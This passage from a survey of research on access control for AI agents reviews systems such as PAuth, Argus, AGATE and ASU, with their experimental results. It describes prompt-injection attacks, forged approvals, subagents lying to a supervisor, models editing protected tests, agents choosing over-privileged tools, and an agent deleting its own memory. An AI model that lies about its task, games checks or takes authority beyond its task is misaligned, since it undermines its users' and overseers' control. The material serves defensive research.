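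*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because malicious text could lead it to loosen its own rules. The approval step prevents this as long as the approver is careful. Another criticism, that Progent can't stop attacks made through the text of the agent's answer, still applies because Progent checks only tool calls.

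*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers prepare rules in advance for each purpose they expect a user to have. No model has to write rules while the agent is working, but the developers have to foresee the purposes.

### Deriving the exact call

PAuth, the design by Sharma and colleagues in which a bank works out the permitted payment from the user's own words, is the most precise of these systems. One of its test tasks asks an agent to find the cheapest item in a shop for under $80, put it in the cart and pay for the cart by bank transfer. The amount appears nowhere in the request, so the bank has to derive it:

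1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to the shop and the bank.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the text into a short program. This model sees only the task and a list of available tools, so a malicious web page can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software traces back from each call in the program to everything that the call depends on. For the transfer, this gives the recipient, an amount equal to the cart total, and two conditions: the item must be within the budget, and the shop must have added it to the cart. Sharma and colleagues call the result an *NL slice*, where NL stands for natural language.
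4. Software turns the slice into rules that the bank can check quickly.
5. As the agent shops, the shop signs every value it returns, including the price and the cart total, together with a record of the call that produced it.
6. When the agent requests the transfer, the bank verifies the shop's signatures, works out the amount itself and compares. If everything matches, it pays. Otherwise it asks the user.

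If the language model can't produce a valid program after two more tries, the service asks before authorising any call for that task. A translation error is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary question than an unauthorised payment.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and made 634 calls that the tasks didn't authorise, for example with a different amount or recipient. When the task descriptions were complete, PAuth let all 100 tasks finish without extra questions. With the original descriptions, it let 71 finish. The other 29 descriptions left out a detail or referred to a file or message. For example, one task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", while the completed description gave the colleague's name, her email address and two channels. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the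 model.

The researchers report that PAuth blocked all 634 unauthorised calls, meaning that the service asked the user for permission. The result shows that PAuth recognises calls that don't fit the task, but a user who approves every request would still let them through.

An agent can look up a detail missing from the task description, such as an email address in a contacts file, and add it before the user signs. This creates another opening for attack, because a hijacked agent could add the attacker's address instead. PAuth highlights the addition but relies on the user to notice if it is wrong. PAuth also requires every service involved to see the whole task, which users may not want.

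### Excess and missing permissions

A defence can do well in these tests and still leave dangerous permissions open. If a model happens to ignore a malicious instruction, the attack fails, and the test doesn't show whether the service would have accepted the call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the four researchers who designed PAuth, measures this directly by checking whether the defence would allow calls that the agent never made.

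In one AgentDojo task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment to $1,200. The attacker wants the agent to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name has to accept both or refuse both. At each step of the task, Ajar presents the defence with calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, and records which ones the defence accepts.

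It then calculates two scores. *Sufficiency* is the share of required calls that the defence allows. *Leakage* is the share of unneeded calls that it allows, weighted by how much harm they could do:

leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls.

The weight *w* is 1 for an action such as reading the wrong file and 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. If the unneeded calls are a balance check, a read of the wrong file and a payment to the attacker, their total weight is 1 + 1 + 27 = 29. A defence that allows only the first two has a leakage of 2/29, or 7%. One that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/29, or 93%, although it allows fewer calls.

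The leakage and sufficiency scores are only useful together, because a defence can eliminate leakage by refusing everything or reach perfect sufficiency by allowing everything. For the same reason, Noyan's 84.4% is only useful alongside the 21% of tasks with a missing permission.

Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two of them differed in leakage by less than 0.009, but the share of tasks the agent finished was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly tighter one. So excess permissions don't always make an agent more useful, and a company can't infer how tight a defence is from how many tasks the agent completes. Another defence was tight partly because it refused calls that the task entitled the agent to make. Leakage also varied with the language model that made the decisions, and even when the researchers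 repeated the same questions, so a single measurement may be misleading.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

If an agent's permissions allow more than one way to do a task, the agent decides how much of its authority to use. Suppose a manager asks an agent to update the name of an employee's supervisor. The agent could make the change either through the normal personnel system, which checks it and notifies people, or by writing directly to the employee database, which bypasses the checks.

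*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

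Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors were the main trigger. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from choosing over-privileged tools. One such method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because a task such as updating a supervisor's name doesn't look harmful. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer weaker tools, its rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27%.

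In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with a privilege label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", added to each tool's description. The label cut choices of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while an irrelevant label about response times didn't cut them for any model.

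But much of this improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. ToolPrivBench doesn't count using a powerful tool as over-privileged if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool works on the second attempt. By this definition, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87%. For Qwen3.5-397B, labels alone raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level raised it to 51.1%.

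Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 20% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again. An issuer that leaves the powerful tools out of the credential doesn't have to rely on the model's restraint, but it does need to know in advance that the ordinary tools will be enough.

### Privilege as a cost in planning

When nobody knows in advance which permissions a task needs, the agent could start with little authority and use a budget to get more, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. The agent always has a small *baseline* of authority. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most it may get without a change of policy, and the organisation sets a *ceiling*, which rules out certain combinations of authority for every agent. Anything above the baseline is leased and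 draws on the budget, which refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and can return authority early to use less.

The price per minute, before a surcharge for repeated requests, is

*s* × (the total weight of the extra authority),

where reading counts 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out or change things. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent with two pays three times. The issuer refuses the third at any price. An agent that has read private data still counts as having it after the lease ends, because the data may remain in its context.

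In the worked example, an agent has to fix a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute because the agent has already seen untrusted comments. Read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository also lets the agent send information out. If the agent takes both permissions for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both, it uses 93, including a small addition for the repeated request.

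Parkinson and colleagues generated the example with a short simulation whose numbers they chose for illustration, so it isn't evidence that agents would plan this way. The experiment with labels suggests that a visible price might affect some models, but not reliably. The limit on how much extra authority an agent can have over time holds however the agent behaves, provided that it can act only through the issuer. This limits exposure rather than harm, because an agent can copy a private file in seconds. In a simulated attack, the hijacked agent still gained read access to eight private repositories before it ran out of budget, and it was prevented from publishing them by the ceiling rather than the price.

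### What the experiments hold fixed

Most of these tests start with a trustworthy statement of what the agent should do. Hagverdiyev supplied the scopes, Noyan used honest task descriptions, and PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume the agent is benevolent but may make mistakes. The attack tests also measure harm mainly by whether the agent makes a call that the task doesn't need. These choices suit hijacking, where an outsider usually wants something unrelated to the user's task.

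A service would refuse the same out-of-scope calls from a misaligned agent, and PAuth explicitly treats the agent as untrusted. But the measured rates are weak evidence about misalignment. The 2,054 out-of-scope choices came mostly from small models that obeyed simple planted instructions. A capable agent with its own aims would have little reason to send requests that it expected the service to refuse. It could look for ways to do harm within its permissions, such as writing a misleading summary of the report it was asked to read, and paired replay would record that run as safe.

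ToolPrivBench comes closer than the other experiments to testing misalignment, because it has no attacker and the models choose to use more authority than they need. But every tool does the task the user requested, so the benchmark measures careless use of authority rather than pursuit of a different goal. To learn how far narrow permissions limit a misaligned agent, researchers would have to give an agent a harmful aim it could advance through permitted calls, then compare the damage under broad and narrow permissions, which none of these experiments did.

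## Experiments on false or stretched declarations of purpose

A service can enforce a scope perfectly and still permit harm if the scope came from a false declaration. Researchers have tested this by attacking the declaration, and their experiments cover five ways it can fail.

| Failure | Example with the billing agent |
|---|---|
| The agent misstates its task | It falsely claims that the manager asked it to open the payroll repository |
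| Untrusted content alters the task | A comment on the bug report contains a fake approval, and the agent accepts it |
| The agent stretches a broad purpose | It treats "Fix the double charging" as permission to issue refunds |
| A delegate changes the purpose | A second agent receives a refund limit of €120 and passes on a limit of €9,000 |
| The approved text differs from the action | The manager approves one change and the agent makes another |

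All the success rates below come from staged attacks with simulated payments and messages, so they can show which defence stops which attack, but not how often such attacks happen.

### The agent misstates its task

An agent may lie to another agent that assigns work. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a supervisor agent that divides a user's requests among nine subagents, each with its own tools and its own area, such as payments or email. One subagent is malicious and tries to take part in tasks outside its area. It can lie once, while doing a task in its own area. The supervisor then handles two to four ordinary tasks. The attack succeeds on a task outside the malicious agent's area if the supervisor asks that agent for advice or approval, or lets it assign the work.

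The researchers tested six kinds of lie, two of which are the simplest form of false declaration. In one, the agent claims without evidence that its role has grown. In the other, it claims its task is still running and that the user's next requests are part of it. The table gives the success rates when the same model played every agent.

| Model | "My role has grown" | "My task is still running" |
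|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 16% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1% | 26% |

Claiming that a task was in progress worked better against five of the six models. An issuer that renews credentials for open tasks should therefore rely on its own record of the task rather than the agent's word.

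Instructions to the supervisor were an unreliable defence. Telling GPT-5.6-Sol not to accept other agents' claims of authority cut the success rate of the role claim from 83% to 26%, but had little effect on the running-task claim. Sending every assignment through the supervisor cut the running-task claim's success rate from 85% to 52%. Qwen3.8-Flash became easier to fool with a running-task claim when it reasoned for longer. Lies could also stay in memory. In one sequence of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the malicious agent made its ninth and last attempt at task 63, but its success rate kept rising until about task 80, when it reached 67%.

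The malicious agent influenced how the supervisor used other agents' tools, and possibly gained access to information meant for those agents, but it never gained the tools themselves. Narrow credentials for each subagent therefore limit what the malicious one can do directly, but not what it can persuade the supervisor to ask of the others.

An agent can also claim that the user requested an action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared nine ways of handling approval for an agent's actions, including their own gateway, ASU. In one scenario, the agent wrote to its long-term memory and falsely claimed that the user had asked it to. The write succeeded under all nine designs because the policy allowed such writes without approval. Kodathala and colleagues advise companies not to let an agent's claim about the user decide whether anyone reviews the action.

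### Untrusted content alters the task

A hijacked agent may pass on, in good faith, a false declaration it has read. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested whether a forged approval could make a model break a rule it had been following. Each of seven programming tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The instructions prohibited changing the tests, but the model's tools allowed it. In some runs, Zhang added a message claiming that a human had authorised the change.

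Across all versions of the instructions and tools, the models edited a protected test in three of 52 runs with the forged approval and in none of 150 runs without it. The 150 included runs in which the model had information that another agent had edited the tests and gotten away with it. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both in a group of seven runs with unrestricted command-line and editing tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the third and undid it on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 made none in 20 runs. Some combinations of model and setting had only two runs, which is too few to rank the models. A credential without write access to the test files would have blocked all three edits despite the forged approval.

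Live agents have also accepted false claims of authority. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked running agents. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent mistook the researcher for the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrator access.

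*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools and ignores false approvals. The program accepts authority only from the operator's settings and from approvals that the surrounding software records when a person gives them, so no text in a file or message can grant permission. In one test, an agent was supposed to process two refunds only if the user had given standing approval, and an attacker had planted a false record of that approval in the agent's memory file. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, AGATE refused the agent's refund request.

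### Checking actions against the user's own words

Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), goes further and derives permissions from what the user typed. It is built into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every file and network operation for programs. Argus accepts text as the user's task only if it arrived through a channel such as the command line or the terminal, which excludes web pages and tool results.

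Given only the user's text, a language model lists the files and network addresses mentioned there and what the agent may do to each. Argus discards any entry that the user's words don't support. For instance, "Summarise report.txt" lets the agent read the file but not delete it.

The user doesn't have to list everything the agent will need. Argus lets the agent read and change files in its working folder and contact addresses that the company has approved, such as a software registry. It also lets the agent read other files unless they are sensitive. Three kinds of operation on things the user didn't name need a further check:

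- sending data to an address that isn't on the approved list
- changing files outside the permitted folders
- deleting files that existed before the task began.

Argus holds the operation while a second language model judges whether the task requires it. If the second model doesn't approve with a confidence of at least 0.7, Argus kills the process that made the request, but the agent can then try another way. Argus also tracks processes that have read passwords or keys, and applies the same check before they send anything to an approved address. The check therefore also applies when an agent reads a key with one command and uploads it with another.

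Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, using real commands on a test machine. They ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
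| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

According to the suite-by-suite results, only GPT-5.1's total with Argus includes the 15 attempts to disable Argus. Without them, that total is 44%. None of the 15 attempts succeeded on any model.

False alarms cause little disruption, since Argus stops only one command and lets the agent carry on. With Argus running, the agents still completed between 96.8% and 98.4% of the users' tasks.

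Argus did worst when the malicious instructions were in the user's own request. GPT-5.1 carried out all 15 of these attacks without Argus and 14 with it. The other three models carried out none with Argus, but two of them, both Claude models, also refused all 15 without it. A user could easily cause this problem by pasting a customer's bug report into the request, because Argus would then treat the customer's text as the user's.

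### The agent stretches a broad purpose

A declaration can be true and still permit too much. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran AGATE on 12 scenarios involving refunds, messages and other business tasks, with three declarations of which tools the agent could use. The broad one listed 22 tools, the minimal one only the tools for that scenario, and the third was empty. AGATE has two main checks. The first is whether anyone has authorised the tool, and the second is for protected files and for data going somewhere it shouldn't.

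| Declaration | Refused for lack of authority | Refused by the data check | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Minimal list | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Empty | 11 | 8 | 19 |

These are counts of refusals rather than of attacks stopped, and one agent can cause several refusals by retrying. They do show that the declaration changes which check has to stop an attack. Once the operator has declared the refund tool, a forged approval for a refund makes no difference to the authority check, because the agent is already allowed to use the tool. Only the data check can still refuse the refund.

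The minimal list produced no more refusals for lack of authority than the broad one, probably because these attacks misuse tools that the task needs. A list of tools can't stop such attacks without also blocking the task. The empty list can stop them, but the researchers didn't measure how many harmless tasks an agent could finish under it.

The data check, which looks for text from untrusted or protected sources in the agent's outgoing requests, also has weaknesses. In one trial it refused a request to delete a mailbox permanently, but the agent rewrote the details and its second request reached the simulated deletion tool. The check also made eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of these blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two resulted from mixing up files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule.

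Argus similarly fails to stop many attacks that look like ordinary work. When the malicious instructions came from web pages, files or search results, between 53% and 80% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 even with Argus in place. Attacks that made the agent run an outsider's commands succeeded at most 7% of the time with Argus. The worst result was for GLM-5.2 on web pages, where Argus flagged every harmless run and 80% of attacks still succeeded. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing wrong content to a file the user asked the agent to edit.

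Standing approvals can be stretched too. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, a user approves a status email and ticks a box to allow similar ones, and the agent then emails someone new. This attack succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole session. In ASU, a standing approval fixes every recipient and account, and only the message text or a capped amount can vary. Under this rule, the attack never succeeded against a simulated user who reads the main details and sometimes misses one. Against a simulated user who approves 30% of requests without reading them, the tick box raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also covered later emails.

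An agent can also stretch its authority by repeating an action. In another scenario, the agent tried to reach $500 by making ten payments of $50. This always worked when the gateway didn't limit the total, but never when it required new approval after a set number of actions or a set total value.

### A delegate changes the purpose

The agent that acts may have received its authority through several other agents. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated an insurance claim to test what can go wrong as authority passes between agents. A client starts the claim, the patient's agent issues an authorisation, the hospital's agent checks it and passes it on, and the insurer's agent decides whether to pay.

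Each agent signs its request with a private key, which shows who sent it. A separate HMAC code, made with a secret key that the agents share, protects the authorisation. The researchers altered one item at a time in 15 tests.

| What changed | What caught it |
|---|---|
| The sender, the request text or the attached data (4 tests) | The sender's signature and the hashes it covers |
| The amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action (5 tests) | A hash of the authorisation |
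| The list of agents or the final recipient (2 tests) | The recorded path |
| A reused request, a reused authorisation or an expired one (3 tests) | Records of earlier use and the expiry time |
| A wider scope at a handover (1 test) | Nothing |

In the last test, the researchers took the permissions that the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent and added permission to approve reimbursements. The software confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it never compared one scope with the next. The test covered only the path check. In the full system, an outsider without the shared key couldn't have made the change unnoticed.

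The hospital's agent does have the shared key. In a separate experiment, the researchers made this agent dishonest. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, computed a new code with the shared key and signed its request with its own private key. The request passed every check. Its signature correctly showed that the hospital had sent it, and the code showed only that someone with the shared key had made the authorisation.

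The insurer needs proof of what the patient's agent originally allowed. One remedy is to keep that agent's signature, which the hospital can't forge, on the authorisation. Another is to use credentials such as macaroons, which an intermediary can narrow but not widen. Either would stop the change to €9,000, but a dishonest hospital could still claim €120 for treatment that never took place.

The full set of checks took about 5 milliseconds per request, not counting network time, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

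### The approved text differs from the action

A person who approves an action usually sees a description of it, which the agent may have written. The agent may also change the action after approval, a flaw researchers have found in released products. European payment rules address both problems for bank customers. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

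ASU applies this idea to any action by an agent, using two protections. *Effect binding* ties an approval to one exact action, including every recipient, amount and file. *Trusted rendering* means that software outside the agent's reach writes the description from the action itself. When an agent requests an action that needs approval, ASU works as follows:

1. The gateway puts the requested action into a standard format, stores it and computes its hash.
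2. It shows the details on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box labelled as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the hash.
4. The gateway carries out the stored action once, ignoring any new version from the agent.

Kodathala and colleagues ran 28 scripted scenarios and replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using simple programs in place of human approvers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded by changing the action after approval and by describing it falsely beforehand.

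| What the approver gets | Action changed after approval | False description |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time code to enter | 100% | 54% |
| The agent's description, with the action fixed | 0% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only, with the action fixed | 0% | 5% |
| ASU's full description, with the action fixed | 0% | 3% |

Effect binding therefore stops the first attack but not the second, because a user who believes a false description will approve the wrong action before the gateway binds it. The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without user approval, such as fetching a web page.

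The figures for false descriptions assume an approver who compares every detail with the task, which no person does. With an approver who trusts the agent's explanation whenever it is visible, ASU did no better than the agent's own description, and 54% of attacks succeeded. Removing the explanation box cut the success rate to 5%. Results with the phone did not differ measurably from those with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, but none of the tests involved an attacker who controlled that display.

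Some companies now let a language model approve an agent's actions, so the researchers also tested 15 models as approvers. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when given the agent's description and refused it when given ASU's. Across 23 attacks, they refused 30% with the agent's description and 98% with ASU's.

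The models also refused 16% of harmless requests with ASU's descriptions, but none with the agent's. Most of these refusals came from the test materials, which used placeholders instead of real email text. The models cited a placeholder as the reason in 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

Neither protection helps if the agent openly asks for something harmful but makes it look routine. The description is accurate and the gateway does exactly what the user approved, so the outcome depends on the approver's judgement. Kodathala and colleagues say ASU can't guarantee protection in this case. Their tests of language models included three such requests, among them a large deletion presented as routine. When shown ASU's description, the models refused these requests at least 88% of the time. But they were also shown the user's original request, which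 hadn't asked for these actions, and that comparison wouldn't help if the harmful action fit what the user had asked for.

An agent can also keep asking. When it could send unlimited requests, the simulated user eventually approved a harmful one every time. Limiting the number of requests cut this rate to between 45% and 60%.

### Who should declare the purpose, when and where

The declaration should come from the user or the operator, through a channel the agent can't write to. Argus and AGATE both work this way, and neither treats the agent's account of its task as a source of authority. The user's request still needs care, since GPT-5.1 failed 14 times out of 15. A sensible precaution would be to separate what the user typed from what they pasted or attached, and to derive permissions only from the typed part.

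The issuer should fix the purpose before the agent reads anything from outside, and treat any later request for more access as a new decision. AGATE's approvals are a reasonable model for these decisions. By default, each approval covers one exact request in one session, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses, though one use would be better for a payment.

The best time to check the declaration is just before the action, against the exact request that the service will carry out. If the authority passed through other agents, the service should also compare the request with what the first agent signed. A check made only when the issuer creates the credential would miss both the changed action and the hospital's €9,000.

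All these checks compare the agent's claim with something the agent doesn't control, such as a stored request or the issuer's record of open tasks. They can catch a lie about a recipient, an amount or another fact that software can look up, but not a lie about the agent's reasons. The researchers scripted the lies or assigned an agent to tell them, so these experiments don't show how often a misaligned agent would lie about its task unprompted.

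## Experiments on authority that ends while the agent is still working

An agent that fixes one bug may finish before its 15-minute token expires, but some agents now work for days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. About 50 Claude Code workflows ran continuously for 11 days to convert 535,496 lines. In that time the project received 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), including 798 between 1 and 4 a.m. on one day.

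One agent working for the full 11 days, or 264 hours, would need 264 one-hour tokens or 1,056 tokens of 15 minutes. At one stage Sumner had 64 agents at work. If 64 agents ran for the full 11 days and a person had to approve every one-hour token, a request would arrive every 56 seconds on average.

The best-known measurements of task length don't directly show how long agents run. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a human expert takes to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model would succeed half the time. A lease, however, expires after a set amount of elapsed time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

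METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report about it in The Information, a technology news site. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 40-hour task takes it eight hours, so it would need eight one-hour tokens in a row. At that rate of doubling, tasks would be about ten times longer within a year. Running times may grow more slowly, because agents get faster too.

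### What the platforms allow

Common platforms limit how long a credential lasts, but most also provide a way to get a new one. The table includes Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs.

| Credential | How long one lasts | How a longer run continues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub app token | 1 hour | The app uses its private key to request another |
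| GitHub Actions job token | Until the job ends, or 24 hours at most | The workflow starts another job |
| AWS role session | Up to 12 hours, or 1 hour if the program used one role to take on another | The program takes on the role again |
| Kubernetes service account token | 1 hour by default | Kubernetes replaces it while the program is running |
| Vault token | Up to 32 days by default | The holder renews it until it reaches that limit, then logs in again |

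Vault makes an exception for long-running services, such as one that keeps database connections open. An administrator can give the service a *periodic token* with a period of, say, 24 hours. The token stays valid as long as the service renews it within each period, and it has no maximum lifetime unless the administrator sets one. An agent with such a token has standing privilege, even though the token is never more than a day from expiry.

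Kubernetes likewise keeps replacing a program's token for as long as the program runs. This suits a web server, which does the same work every day. An agent's program can keep running after its task is finished, and the platform cannot detect that the task is over.

### Five ways to continue

When a task outlasts its credential, the company can let the agent continue in several ways, which differ in what the issuer checks before granting more time.

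| Method | What the issuer checks | Work at risk | When it recreates standing privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | That the agent is running or its task is open | The current operation, if a renewal fails | When nobody closes the task |
| Long-lived refresh token | That the refresh token is genuine and still valid | Whatever is in progress when the refresh token ends | For as long as the refresh token works |
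| Renewal at checkpoints | The state of the work and the next stage | Everything since the last checkpoint | When every checkpoint passes automatically |
| Fresh human approval | Whatever the person looks at | Anything that can't wait for an answer | When the person approves the rest of the run at once |
| Splitting the task | That each piece has its own narrow scope | The current piece | When the agent can get a credential for any piece at any time |

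Automatic renewal interrupts the work least. The software requests a new token before the old one expires to avoid a gap. Kubernetes does this when 80% of the lifetime has passed, which leaves 12 minutes of a one-hour token to retry a failed request. A stricter version is the *heartbeat*, in which the software that controls the agent has to keep confirming that the agent should continue. Zhu and Wang note that this limits how long the agent keeps its authority if that software is lost. A heartbeat wouldn't stop a hijacked agent whose controlling software is working normally.

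A *refresh token* is a second credential that the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens. When a GitHub app acts for a user, for example, its access token can last eight hours and its refresh token six months. Each exchange also returns a new refresh token, so access can continue indefinitely. The access token's short lifetime then helps only against a thief who can't also take the refresh token.

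Suppose the billing agent must find the bug, write a repair and then refund the customers. At a checkpoint after each stage, separate software could run the tests and compare the agent's next request with the manager's instructions before issuing another token. Neither check relies on the agent's own progress report.

Human approval allows the broadest check, but nobody can give it properly every 56 seconds. Sumner supervised the process rather than approving each step, and spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and having Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Surapani and colleagues also want a person to be able to intervene while an agent is working, which doesn't require approving every renewal.

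Splitting the task works well if the pieces are independent. Bun's original code had 1,448 files, and each translation agent needed to produce only a few new ones. If one agent had lost its authority, the others could have carried on. But METR deliberately tests tasks that people can't easily split, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Nobody can write the later scopes for that kind of task in advance.

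Agents working on independent pieces of a task may still share resources. About two minutes after Sumner started translating all the files, one agent ran a command that set uncommitted work aside, another restored set-aside work, and a further command discarded uncommitted changes. The agents disrupted one another because they were working in the same folder. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid every version-control command except ones that commit a specific file. If each agent also had a credential that permitted only such commits, an agent that ignored the instructions couldn't have repeated the accident.

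### Half-finished work

A badly timed expiry can leave a system in a worse state than if the agent had never started. Suppose the billing agent has to refund 1,000 customers and its token expires when it has refunded 600 of them. Starting again from the beginning would refund those 600 twice, while stopping would leave the other 400 without a refund.

As in the CapLease system of Xu and colleagues, the remedy is a record outside the agent that shows which refunds have gone through. Restoring the agent from a saved copy isn't enough. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, the model may write a slightly different request after a restore, and the service then treats it as new. An action that has already used up its authority can then happen again, unless the system replays the recorded result.

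The issuer could also plan for expiry by refusing to start a batch that the credential won't last long enough to finish, or by leaving the agent a small permission for cleaning up. The billing agent, for example, might lose the right to make refunds but keep the right to mark the batch as incomplete. The clean-up permission should be narrow and short-lived, because otherwise it becomes another way to extend access.

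*Always-On Agents* found "almost no coded work" on retiring a token once its authority lapses, or on undoing what an agent did under authority it no longer has. There appear to be no published experiments in which a credential expires during a run of many hours. The nearest evidence comes from studies that revoke an agent's authority while it is working.

After either revocation or expiry, a request that would have worked earlier should fail. But an agent can know its expiry time in advance, and it might use that knowledge to stop at a sensible point or to rush an irreversible step through before the deadline. Experiments with unexpected revocation can't show which it would do.

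### Checking authority at the moment of the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), first posted in July and later revised, is the most detailed of these studies. It starts with a common situation in which an agent reads that a manager has approved the release of a program. While the agent prepares the release, the manager withdraws the approval. The release service confirms that the program hasn't changed since the agent prepared it, then publishes it, and the agent reports success.

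Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorisation*, under which a service makes a lasting change only if it has a complete justification at that moment. To update ticket 42 in a support system, for example, the justification might need five parts:

- **A live grant.** The approval covers this update, and nobody has withdrawn it.
- **Current premises.** The ticket is still at the version for which the person gave approval.
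- **Completed dependencies.** Any earlier step that must finish first has finished.
- **An exact match.** The request has the same target, operation and content as the approved action.
- **An eligible path.** The agent or branch of work making the request hasn't been cancelled or replaced.

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, but it covers only version 7. A service that checks each part separately could find a live grant in approval 3 and the current version number in approval 4, and accept the update even though no live approval covers version 8.

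In logical terms, the service should require that

∃*J* ∀*k*: justification *J* satisfies condition *k*.

The careless service checks only that

∀*k* ∃*J*: some justification *J* satisfies condition *k*,

which allows a different justification for each condition.

The service also has to make the check and the change in one *atomic* step, so that no other change can come between them. Santos-Grueiro tested several weaker designs with separate services for approvals and tickets. Rereading the approval just before the update caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the rereading and the update. Computer-checked proofs show that the atomic version never makes a change without a valid justification, provided that every change goes through the service, the rules list every relevant fact and the issuers are honest.

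### Authority that changes during a task

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks to find out how agents respond when authority changes. Each task required reading records, preparing a change and writing it to a service. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held.

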